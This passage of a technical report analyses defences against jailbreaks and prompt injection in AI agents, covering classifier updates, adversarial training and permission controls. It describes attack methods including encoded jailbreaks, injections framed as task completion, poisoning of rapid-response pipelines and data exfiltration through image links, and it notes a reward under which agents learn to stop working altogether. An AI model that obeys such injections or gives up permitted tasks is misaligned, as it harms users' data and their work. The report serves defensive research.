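| PAIR | A model repeatedly refines the harmful prompt | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an affirmative opening |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Gives many examples of a model complying | Gives more examples |
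| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

The training attacks, the test attacks and the unseen variants each covered 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one group. The defenders saw between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to generate similar attacks.

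Peng and colleagues compared five update methods. One refitted a classifier on embeddings, another added examples to the detector's prompt, and a third fine-tuned the detector with LoRA. The fourth used a language model to write pattern rules, test them against harmless prompts and revise them up to five times. The fifth added a defensive reminder to the end of the user's prompt and left the detector unchanged.

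Fine-tuning worked best. After the defenders had seen one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate, measured over attack prompts and averaged across the three systems, more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for the unseen variants. The rules reduced it more than 15-fold for the same strategies but were less effective against the variants, probably because they matched the form of the known attacks. A pattern that recognises a Caesar cipher will not match Morse code, although the strategy is the same. The classifier on embeddings also lost much of its advantage on the variants.

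The generated examples mattered more than the single real one. After fine-tuning without variants, attacks across the known and unseen forms still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. In the test without variants, the researchers repeated the real example until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from variety, not the amount of training. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped the fine-tuned detector, though less consistently.

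All five methods made the systems refuse more harmless prompts. The increase was small for fine-tuning, partly because the researchers reset the threshold to keep the old refusal rate. They drew the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, and they acknowledge that part of the result probably reflects a better fit to that collection. A company whose traffic differs from WildChat could see more false alarms.

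The study also assumes that the defender will recognise a successful attack afterwards. A human or automatic reviewer has more time than a detector that must respond before the user gets an answer, and a harmful answer is evidence of a jailbreak. After an indirect injection, however, the visible answer may be an ordinary summary and the evidence may be a single tool call in a log, so the reviewer has to compare the agent's actions with what the user wanted.

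Even a perfect update comes too late for the first victims. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response more suitable where each failure does limited harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges with the system. An attack hidden in a forwarded tax document meets neither condition.

### What later studies found

Later work on jailbreaks and malicious prompts mostly supports the idea that a few examples can improve a detector considerably. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) first tested Llama Guard on attacks that its training had not covered. Llama Guard caught 72% of harmful requests in plain language but only 12% of the same requests in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. The paper then introduced a small detector that identifies unusual prompts and trains on them one at a time. Across ten attack types, this detector reached its best detection rate after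 a median of two prompts, although some attacks took up to 38. Attacks written in Base64 or Zulu were among the slowest to learn.

Those figures are optimistic because the training set contained only attacks that the system had already identified as unusual. The experiment did not test what would happen if the system also trained on harmless prompts that looked unusual.

Chen and colleagues found that varied training examples helped when they retrained ProtectAI's detector. On prompts set aside for testing, its accuracy was 82% before retraining and 81% after a first round of retraining on plain variants, which resembled the known attacks. Training on variants that the old detector had missed raised accuracy to about 93%. Training on simple rewordings raised it to 94%, so the more elaborate search for missed attacks had no clear advantage in this test. With twice as many rounds of generation,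 the plain variants also raised accuracy to 93%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would handle an entirely new type of attack.

Classifier updates have been studied less for indirect injection. Google's account comes closest to direct confirmation, because Google generates variants of new injections and retrains its classifiers on them. Gavish says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but he gives no success rates and attributes the change to training of the main model. His account has no equivalent of the 240-fold figure, which should not be applied to email or web pages.

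Three papers give reasons to expect a smaller effect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how detectors behave when attacks change, cites work in which several commercial detectors failed on indirect attacks. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) states that trained detectors need retraining for each new style of indirect attack, and *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) makes a similar point about agents. Both of these papers propose alternatives to detection, so stressing this weakness helps their case. *MINE*, for example, tries to keep the content most relevant to the user's question, whatever the rest contains.

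*AlignSentinel* (2026) reports better results. Its detector made almost no errors on injections in tool results and performed well on 100 examples from a benchmark outside its training data. If such results hold more widely, a detector might need fewer updates. But those 100 examples used five attack methods from the benchmark, so they can't show how the detector would handle a method that nobody has yet described.

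An update can stop the compliance notice and close variants of it, but an adaptive attacker can then look for another disguise. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues worked even against several detectors combined.

### Resetting the threshold

A retrained detector may give the same email a different score, so the old threshold may no longer produce the old error rate. To reset it, the developers run the new detector on a large set of harmless items and choose a threshold *t* for which

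(number of harmless items with a score above *t*) / (number of harmless items) ≤ α,

where α is the false positive rate they are willing to accept. Among the thresholds that satisfy this condition, the lowest catches the most attacks.

The harmless items should not come from the training data, because the detector is likely to do unusually well on it. Peng and colleagues set their threshold on training data, which is another reason to treat their small increase in refusals with caution.

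The test also needs enough harmless items. If a detector flags none of *n* independent harmless items, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 items with no false alarms, and supporting the one-in-11,000 rate in the earlier example requires about 33,000.

### Retesting old attacks and harmless traffic

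The retest has to cover the new attack, harmless traffic and the attacks that the old version caught. The simplest way to test the new attack is to generate a set of variants, train on some and test on the rest, as Google does when it retrains its classifiers. This prevents the detector from passing by memorising the test items, but if one model wrote all the variants from one report, the detector may again pass by recognising their shared style.

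*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the size of this problem on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, then tested them both on held-out items from the training datasets and on whole datasets left out of training. AUC was 8 to 16.5 points higher (out of 100) on the held-out items than on the left-out datasets. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on the dataset. A comparable test for an update would leave all variants of some reports out of training, or have different people and models write the test attacks.

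The harmless traffic needs variety too. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) changes the structure of prompts, for example by wrapping them in JSON, a format tools often use to return data, or by surrounding them with other text. These changes mainly increased false positives, because the detectors had learned to associate certain surface forms with attacks. The benchmark also includes harmless text from medicine, law, finance and programming. A company that tests its new detector only on chat messages could miss that it now flags the calendar entries and invoices an agent reads.

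Finally, Google simulates attacks on whole applications, such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the changed defence, because the result also depends on the main model.

### Releasing the new version in stages

Cisco's system has three parts, which Swanda and colleagues call platforms. The threat intelligence platform collects reports and turns them into rules and generated attacks. The data platform stores prompts, labels and the results of every detector version. The release platform deploys new versions.

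Cisco separates its fast protection, which consists of rules, from its slow protection. Before releasing a rule, the company runs it on all stored prompts and examines what has changed, then tests it in a staging environment together with the other detectors. The software can reuse the other detectors' scores for the stored prompts because those scores have not changed, so the test is quick and takes little compute. The company then releases the rule to customers gradually.

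Detection models and the logic that combines their results are the slow part to update, taking several days to weeks to release. The company first runs the new version beside the current one, outside live service, and compares their decisions on a selected set of prompts. Threat analysts and the people responsible for the models review the differences. If the new model makes a systematic error, they can correct it with a rule.

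The new version then runs in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but only the old version's decisions take effect. The company checks for changes in the false positive rate, recall and the total share of items flagged, and then moves customers over gradually. It never edits a version after release. Each new version runs alongside its predecessor, so the company can switch a customer back if something goes wrong.

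This caution is useful even when an update has passed its tests, because an unchanged average can hide a large change in which items are flagged. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 10,000 of 1,000,000 harmless items, but only 8,000 of the flagged items are the same. The false positive rate is still 1%, but the new version blocks 2,000 items that the old one allowed. If many of those are one company's invoices, that company's agent may suddenly stop working. Swanda and colleagues note that consistent behaviour across retraining is hard to guarantee, whereas a new rule has a predictable effect.

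The paper gives no detection rates for the system and does not report how long a typical rule takes. It is useful as a description of a working procedure from the people who built it, but it doesn't show that the procedure works better than others.

### How updates go wrong

The most common danger is that the detector learns the reported wording instead of the attack. The generated variants are meant to prevent this, but they can introduce errors. Peng and colleagues found that the model generating them sometimes changed the strategy or lost the harmful purpose. For example, a variant that should have asked how to build a bomb instead asked how to make an emergency warning device from household items. Since the pipeline labels its variants as attacks, such mistakes teach the detector to block harmless requests, and a reviewer who checks only the original report will not catch them.

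Training a detector mostly on the compliance notice may also make it worse at recognising older attacks or harmless text, because its parameters change to fit the notice. Developers can reduce this risk by including old attacks and harmless examples in every update, or by using LoRA.

Yang and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in plain language. Both methods reached a median detection rate of 100% on the new attacks. On the plain prompts, the median F1 score was 85% after LoRA and 80% after full fine-tuning. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, a detector that flagged every prompt would score

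2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%.

The fully fine-tuned detector may therefore have flagged nearly everything. Separate miss and false positive rates would have settled the question.

The same study trained one detector on all ten attack types in turn, and the authors conclude that it retained its knowledge of earlier ones. However, they describe testing it after each update on the attack it had just learned. To detect forgetting, they would have had to test it again on the first attack after training it on the tenth.

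Attackers can also corrupt the update itself. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked the *Rapid Response* procedure, which they say Anthropic uses in its safeguards against the most dangerous kinds of misuse. They assumed that an attacker can submit jailbreaks but can't change labels or harmless training data. Each poisoned jailbreak worked normally when a reviewer tested it, but it contained a hidden prompt injection. The injection made the model that writes variants produce classifier training examples of the attacker's choice.

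Eighteen poisoned reports accounted for about 1% of the 6,000 training examples. In one set of tests, the retrained detector flagged every harmless question written in a chosen format, such as JSON or multiple choice. In another, it flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. The researchers could also make the detector associate an unrelated topic with safe text. When they added that topic to harmful requests, the detector missed up to 96% of them.

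Tests before release would catch some of these errors. A detector that blocks all JSON would immediately fail on an agent's ordinary traffic, but one that blocks mentions of a single company might pass because few test items contain the name. Missed attacks would be even harder to find, because the detector misses them only when they include a topic the attacker chose, and the defender does not know which topic that is.

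Huang and colleagues tried two defences. A language model that screened incoming reports missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing the model that wrote the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, worked better, reducing the false positive rate in the law test from 98% to zero. But the researchers used fixed attack templates and expect that an adaptive attacker could get past this defence too.

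They conclude that a rapid-response system cannot have fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoned data at once. Their experiments show a tension between the three but do not prove that they are incompatible. The SecAlign result suggests that developers can reduce the risk without abandoning quick updates. Developers could also limit how many training examples come from any one reporter and have people inspect a sample of the generated variants. Both measures would slow the update, so a company under attack will be tempted to skip them.

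## How model training responds to new attacks

If the disguised compliance notice gets past the injection classifier, the model reads it along with the rest of the user's mail, and the outcome depends on the model's training. Unlike a classifier that receives only the text, the model has the user's request in its context, so it can learn to treat the same sentence differently depending on where it came from.

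A bad update to the model can also affect everything the assistant does, including its work on mail that contains no attack, whereas a bad update to a classifier makes it flag the wrong emails.

### Examples, comparisons and rewards

Developers start with a set of tasks in which software has inserted an injection into something the agent reads. The training methods differ in the feedback they give the model on its response.

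In supervised training, the developers first let the agent carry out a task on clean content and record its actions. They then insert the injection and train the model to produce the recorded actions anyway. He and colleagues write the quantity to minimise, slightly simplified here, as

−Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the recorded action at step *t*, *H*′ₜ is the context at that step with the attacker's text in it, and π is the probability that the model assigns to the action. The sum is small if the model would still write the summary with the compliance notice in front of it. A defence called StruQ works this way. Its weakness is that the model only copies correct actions and gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

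Preference training also shows the model what to avoid. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to the same contaminated text, one that answers the user and one that follows the injection, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign, the model that resisted most of the poisoned reports in the previous section, applies this method to agents. StruQ and both versions of SecAlign use injections that people wrote by hand or generated from templates, so the training data includes a new kind of attack only if somebody adds it.

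In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself, and software scores the result. Let *U* be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*).

The agent gets a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The table compares this with a simpler reward that only punishes successful attacks.

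| What the email assistant does | *U* | *A* | Reward *U* × (1 − *A*) | Reward 1 − *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary and ignores the injection | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes the summary and forwards the documents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forwards the documents and writes no summary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops when it sees the suspicious email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A common training algorithm has the agent attempt the same task several times and calculates (*r* − μ)/σ for each attempt, where *r* is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

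### Why a model can learn to give up

Under the simpler reward, stopping earns as much as doing the job properly and avoids the risk of obeying the injection. If an agent that keeps working obeys the injection 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.7. An agent that always stops earns 1, so training will favour stopping. The developers would then measure an attack success rate of zero, but the assistant would no longer summarise any mailbox containing a suspicious message.

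Multiplying by *U* removes the reward for stopping, but He and colleagues found that training still made the agent less useful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on two collections of attacks. Before training, it completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks when no attack was present. After reinforcement learning with the full reward, it completed 29.9% or 25.8%, depending on the collection. When they used supervised training instead, it completed about 16% with either collection.

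One probable cause is that the agent gets a single score for a long series of actions. An agent that ignores the compliance notice but stops halfway through the summary scores zero, the same as one that sends the tax documents to a stranger. The score does not indicate which step went wrong. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the group average and the agent learns nothing from that task.

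He and colleagues trained the agent to check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect the task and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. Outside content can supply information for that goal but cannot create a new one. For example, if the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, it can take the amount from the bill, but it can't start paying bills because of an email.

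They also scored individual tokens. During training, the developers know exactly which text is the injection, so they can measure how likely the model would be to produce each token under two different notes, one telling it to ignore the injection and one telling it to obey. The score for a token *y* is

log [π(*y* | context, "ignore it") / π(*y* | context, "obey it")].

A token's score is positive if it fits the user's task better than the attacker's, and negative if it fits the attacker's better. If the assistant writes half a good summary and then starts searching for tax documents, training can now reinforce the summary and discourage the search.

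Another small model, Qwen3-4B, originally completed 60 of 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 59 after training with the two checks, and 63 when the training also included the token score. One fixed attack succeeded on 46.2% of attacked tasks against the original model, 2.4% after training with the two checks, and 1.4% when the token score was added. A difference of a few completed tasks may be chance, but the agent did not become noticeably less useful.

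### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

All of these methods need attacks to train on, and people can write only a limited number. OpenAI's December 2025 post describes how the company automates the search for attacks on Atlas, the browser agent from the email example.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trains with reinforcement learning. It proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker can learn more from each failure than an outside attacker could.

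In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that did not appear in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

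When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against them, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. This training recently produced a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's parameters), which OpenAI rolled out to all Atlas users. The company also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

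OpenAI delivered the checkpoint as a security update to an existing product. Developers can therefore sometimes patch a model between major releases.

The post is less informative about how well the loop works. It gives no attack success rates before or after the update and no time between discovery and release. The same update also strengthened the safeguards around the model, so even a drop in successful attacks could not have been attributed to training alone. OpenAI claims only "early promise". It is also unclear whether an agent trained on the attacks that an automated attacker finds will resist attacks that it did not find.

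### A more successful attacker can produce a weaker defender

He and colleagues tested this with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which also train a language model to write injections. Each tool attacked agents on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. The researchers collected the successful injections, trained the agents on them, and then tested the agents on 40 combinations from *AgentDojo*, a separate benchmark.

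The test used three attacks that the agents had not seen in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting a chat system uses to separate one speaker from another. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are adaptive. They make up to about 250 attempts per task, with one language model rewriting the injection after each failure and another scoring how close the attempt came to succeeding. The researchers reported the highest of the three success rates for each agent.

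PISmith was more successful than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 4,282. In most cases, however, PISmith's larger collection did not produce the more robust agent. The table gives the share of the 40 test tasks that the strongest unseen attack broke, with the number of tasks in brackets.

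| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four setups, but only the gap in the top row is large. The others amount to one or two tasks. Even the top-row gap of 20 percentage points is slightly less than two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent (the standard error of the difference is then about 11 points). The experiment is good evidence that a more successful attack tool does not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that such a tool usually makes the defence worse.

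The supervised agents look more robust than the agents trained with reinforcement learning, but they also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so some of their apparent robustness may come from doing less.

#### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues suggest that the attack tools repeat themselves, because a tool that finds a working strategy earns the most reward by reusing it on other tasks. One such strategy is to announce that the user's request is complete and then introduce the next "step". Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list, so that it looks like part of the work in progress. Thousands of injections may be variations on these two strategies, and an agent trained on them may learn to resist only those two strategies.

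Both tools encourage variety in wording, which an attacker can achieve by changing capital letters, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant sentences. The *Rapid Response* study of classifiers found that the variety of training examples matters more than their number. The PIPETTE results suggest that the examples need to vary in their method of attack.

To measure that kind of variety, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical method reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring strategies. Another language model judged how completely these strategies explained unseen ChatInject attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. For PISmith, the score stayed flat or gradually fell after the first two rounds, even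 though the tool kept finding successful injections.

#### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE gives its attacker an additional reward for successful attacks that the known strategies do not explain:

*r*꜀ₒᵥ = *A* × (1 − *E*).

Here *A* is 1 if the attack succeeds, and *E* is the score for how completely the known strategies explain it. An injection that rewords a known strategy has an *E* close to 1 and earns almost no extra reward. Multiplying by *A* prevents the attacker from earning the extra reward with meaningless text, which is new but doesn't succeed as an attack. PIPETTE rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the extra reward by returning to a strategy it used earlier.

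The strategies that PIPETTE found explained the unseen attacks better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Training on its attacks also produced the most robust agent in all four setups. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest unseen attack broke 20.0% of test tasks after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training. On Llama, it broke 10.0% after reinforcement learning and 5.0% after supervised training.

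PIPETTE's attacker also broke more training tasks than PISmith's, with success rates of 70.5% on Qwen3-4B and 41.1% on Llama. A high success rate is therefore not harmful in itself. But PIPETTE also collected more injections than the other tools and sampled them differently, so variety may not explain the whole improvement, and He et al. do not claim that it does.

They then combined the new attacks with their training method, including the two checks and the token scores, and compared the resulting model with other trained models. The next table shows the share of the 40 tasks on which the genetic search found a successful attack.

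| Model | Before further training | With another published defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

SecOPD trains a model to imitate a teacher that sees the same content without the injection. On *AgentDojo*, five fixed attacks succeeded against the trained model 0.5% of the time on average, compared with 30% for the genetic search. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the gap resembles the earlier results for detectors, which also did much worse against adaptive attackers.

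The original training of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B included an "instruction hierarchy", which teaches a model to prioritise the developer's and the user's instructions over outside content. The genetic search still broke 37 of the 40 tasks. Teaching the general rule was evidently not enough in this case, but further training on varied attacks helped a great deal.

PIPETTE's training improved robustness but lowered the rate at which Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task under the genetic search, from 97.5% to 90.0%. PIPETTE adds no separate detector and does not run the agent twice, so the only added computation at run time is the extra reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, this changed the average time per task by between −0.5 and +0.6 seconds, depending on the type of task.

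#### How far the results reach

The researchers chose the 40 test tasks from those that fixed attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe a stress test and do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. Each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so PIPETTE's result on Llama represents a single broken task. The attacking model was small, with four billion parameters, and received no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker or a longer search might do better. A language model judged the strategies, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

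PIPETTE also ran only one round of attack and training, so it could not find any new weaknesses in the retrained agent. OpenAI's loop is meant to run continuously and could find such weaknesses, but OpenAI has not published the measurements needed to compare the two approaches.

### Results across model releases

System cards, which developers publish with new models, provide broader but less controlled evidence. They describe finished models, so they can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of better reasoning or other changes.

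Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. The benchmark extends a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Participants tried to make leading models take harmful, irreversible actions, such as leaking private data or moving money, in 28 new scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models.

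The table gives the chance that an attacker finds at least one successful attack within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The rate of successful attacks fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. It hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and the less capable versions had higher rates than GPT-5.5. A newer model is therefore not automatically much harder to attack, and a developer who switches to a cheaper version may lose more protection than the last upgrade provided.

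The comparison between companies needs some caution because Anthropic ran the tests and sells a competing product. However, it tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any effect of that difference would favour the competitors. The attacks are also fixed, so the benchmark measures resistance to techniques that people had already found by early 2026.

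Adaptive tests in the same system card also show improvement, though less evenly. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended reasoning and without additional safeguards (a later section covers results with safeguards).

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
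| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Opus 5 is clearly more robust than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, but the ranking of the models changes between settings. Mythos 5 came second on the IPI benchmark and did well in coding, yet almost 30% of attack attempts succeeded against it in a browser. Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the IPI benchmark but much better in a browser. Robustness in one setting is a poor guide to robustness in another, so a developer building a browser agent needs results from browser tests.

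Extended reasoning had no consistent effect. For Opus 4.8, it lowered the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

In coding, the size of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 also depends on what is counted. The share of successful attempts fell by a factor of about 12, but the number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts fell only from 23 to 13 out of 40. A persistent attacker could therefore still break about a third of the scenarios. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

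Robustness to injection does not always improve from one release to the next. *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, a blog post by cozypet, reports that Anthropic's own figures showed that Opus 4.8 without safeguards was less robust than Opus 4.7. If so, a user who upgraded for other reasons would have depended more on the surrounding safeguards.

The tests have changed too often to extend the trend further back. In an earlier test of Anthropic's browser extension, also without added safeguards, an automated attacker succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 and in 8.0% against Opus 4.5. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 comes from different environments and from attacks by professional red-teamers, so it does not mean that the newer model was four times as vulnerable.

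### What repeated attempts reveal

Older figures for Opus 4.5 illustrate how success grows with persistence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been

- 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38% with ten attempts, and
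- 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% with 100.

The gap is small at ten attempts and very large at 100. As with CAISI's repeated attempts, the most likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker succeeds quickly in the easy ones, and the remaining attempts are in scenarios where the model rarely or never fails. Attempts that use similar attacks also tend to fail together, which has the same effect.

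A simple model with two kinds of scenario fits the figures quite well. Suppose that in 61% of scenarios each attempt has a 7.7% chance of success, and that the other 39% are impossible to break. The success rates would then be

- 0.61 × 0.077 ≈ 4.7% with one attempt,
- 0.61 × (1 − 0.923¹⁰) ≈ 33.6% with ten, and
- 0.61 × (1 − 0.923¹⁰⁰) ≈ 61% with 100.

The last figure is slightly below the measured 63%, so attacks probably do eventually succeed in a few of the "impossible" scenarios. Other mixtures would also fit, and the difficulty of real scenarios surely varies more smoothly. But the example shows why developers can't use the single-attempt rate alone to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker.

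In the IPI results, repeated attempts also succeeded less often than they would if each attempt were independent. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. For Opus 4.8, the single-attempt rate of 0.5% would give 7.2%, compared with the measured 5.5%.

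The Opus 4.5 figures can't be compared directly with the IPI table, although both benchmarks came from Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 identifies the older one as Agent Red Teaming (ART), which had different scenarios and attacks. The difference between 33.6% within ten attempts and 2.0% within 15, a factor of about 17, may therefore be partly due to the change of benchmark. Anthropic stopped reporting ART because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. This suggests progress after Opus 4.5, but doesn't show how much of it would carry over to new attacks.

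Tests outside the laboratories have the same limitation. In June, the software developer Willison (2026) described a challenge in which some 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Training was not the agent's only defence, because its prompt also explicitly told it not to act on instructions in emails. Willison thinks the laboratories' training does make injections much harder, which matches his own experience, but he still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The 6,000 attempts were not an independent random sample of future attacks, because the next attacker may use a technique that nobody in the challenge tried. Even if they were, the true success rate could be as high as one in 2,000.

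## Controls that do not depend on recognising an attack

Classifiers and training make it less likely that the disguised compliance notice will take over the email assistant. Fixed controls, which ordinary software enforces outside the model, limit the damage if it does.

To steal the tax documents, the attacker needs the model to read the email, find the documents and send them somewhere the attacker can collect them. A control that makes any one of these steps impossible prevents the theft, even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instructions.

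### Permissions and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises unread mail does not need to search the archive, send messages or delete anything. If its credentials cover only unread messages, a hijacked model can still request a search for tax documents, but the mail server will reject the request. Forbidding such searches in the system prompt is much weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction.

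Restricting an assistant's permissions is difficult because its tasks vary. A user may give it a task that doesn't involve sending messages, then ask it to answer an invitation an hour later. Developers can grant permissions for one task at a time, or let the assistant save drafts that only the user can send.

Permissions can also fail when two parts of a system share a resource. In March 2026, Willison described such a case at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline used another agent to sort incoming bug reports. That agent had no access to the keys for publishing new versions, but it shared stored files with the publishing process, so an attacker who hijacked it could use those files to reach the keys. An outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline's product before the company fixed the problem.

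A sandbox is an environment, such as a virtual machine, that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. If the email assistant writes a program to read a spreadsheet attachment and runs it in a sandbox, the program can open the attachment but not the user's other files or saved passwords. The sandbox does not protect the mailbox, because the assistant reaches it through a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

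Some coding agents instead keep a list of supposedly harmless commands that they run without asking. The security company PromptArmor found that a command on the list in Snowflake's Cortex agent could contain a second command that downloaded and ran malicious code. Willison distrusts such lists and prefers to restrict the process, assuming that a command can do anything its process has permission to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of restriction, called sandboxing, as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

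### Limits on outgoing traffic

A network rule can restrict an agent to a list of permitted destinations. If a hijacked agent tries to upload tax documents to a server that is not on the list, the connection fails.

The rule has to cover more than the agent's own requests, because an agent can also leak data through an image or a link in its answer (Willison, 2023, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*). An image's web address can contain stolen text, which the user's device sends to the attacker's server when it loads the image. A network rule also does not stop an ordinary email, because the mail server has to be a permitted destination, so mail needs its own rule about recipients.

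Attackers may be able to collect data even from a permitted destination. In January 2026, Willison reported on an attack against the email product Superhuman that closely resembles the example in this report. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, and an injection in one message made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others to the attacker. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, which anyone can create to collect data. That month, PromptArmor showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could leak files through Anthropic's servers, which were on its list of permitted destinations. The attacker needed only an Anthropic account to receive them.

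### Asking the user to confirm

When an irreversible action is too useful to forbid but too harmful to allow unchecked, a developer can have the software ask the user first. Sending an email is one example, because the sender usually can't take it back. Moving a message to the bin is less serious because the user can restore it.

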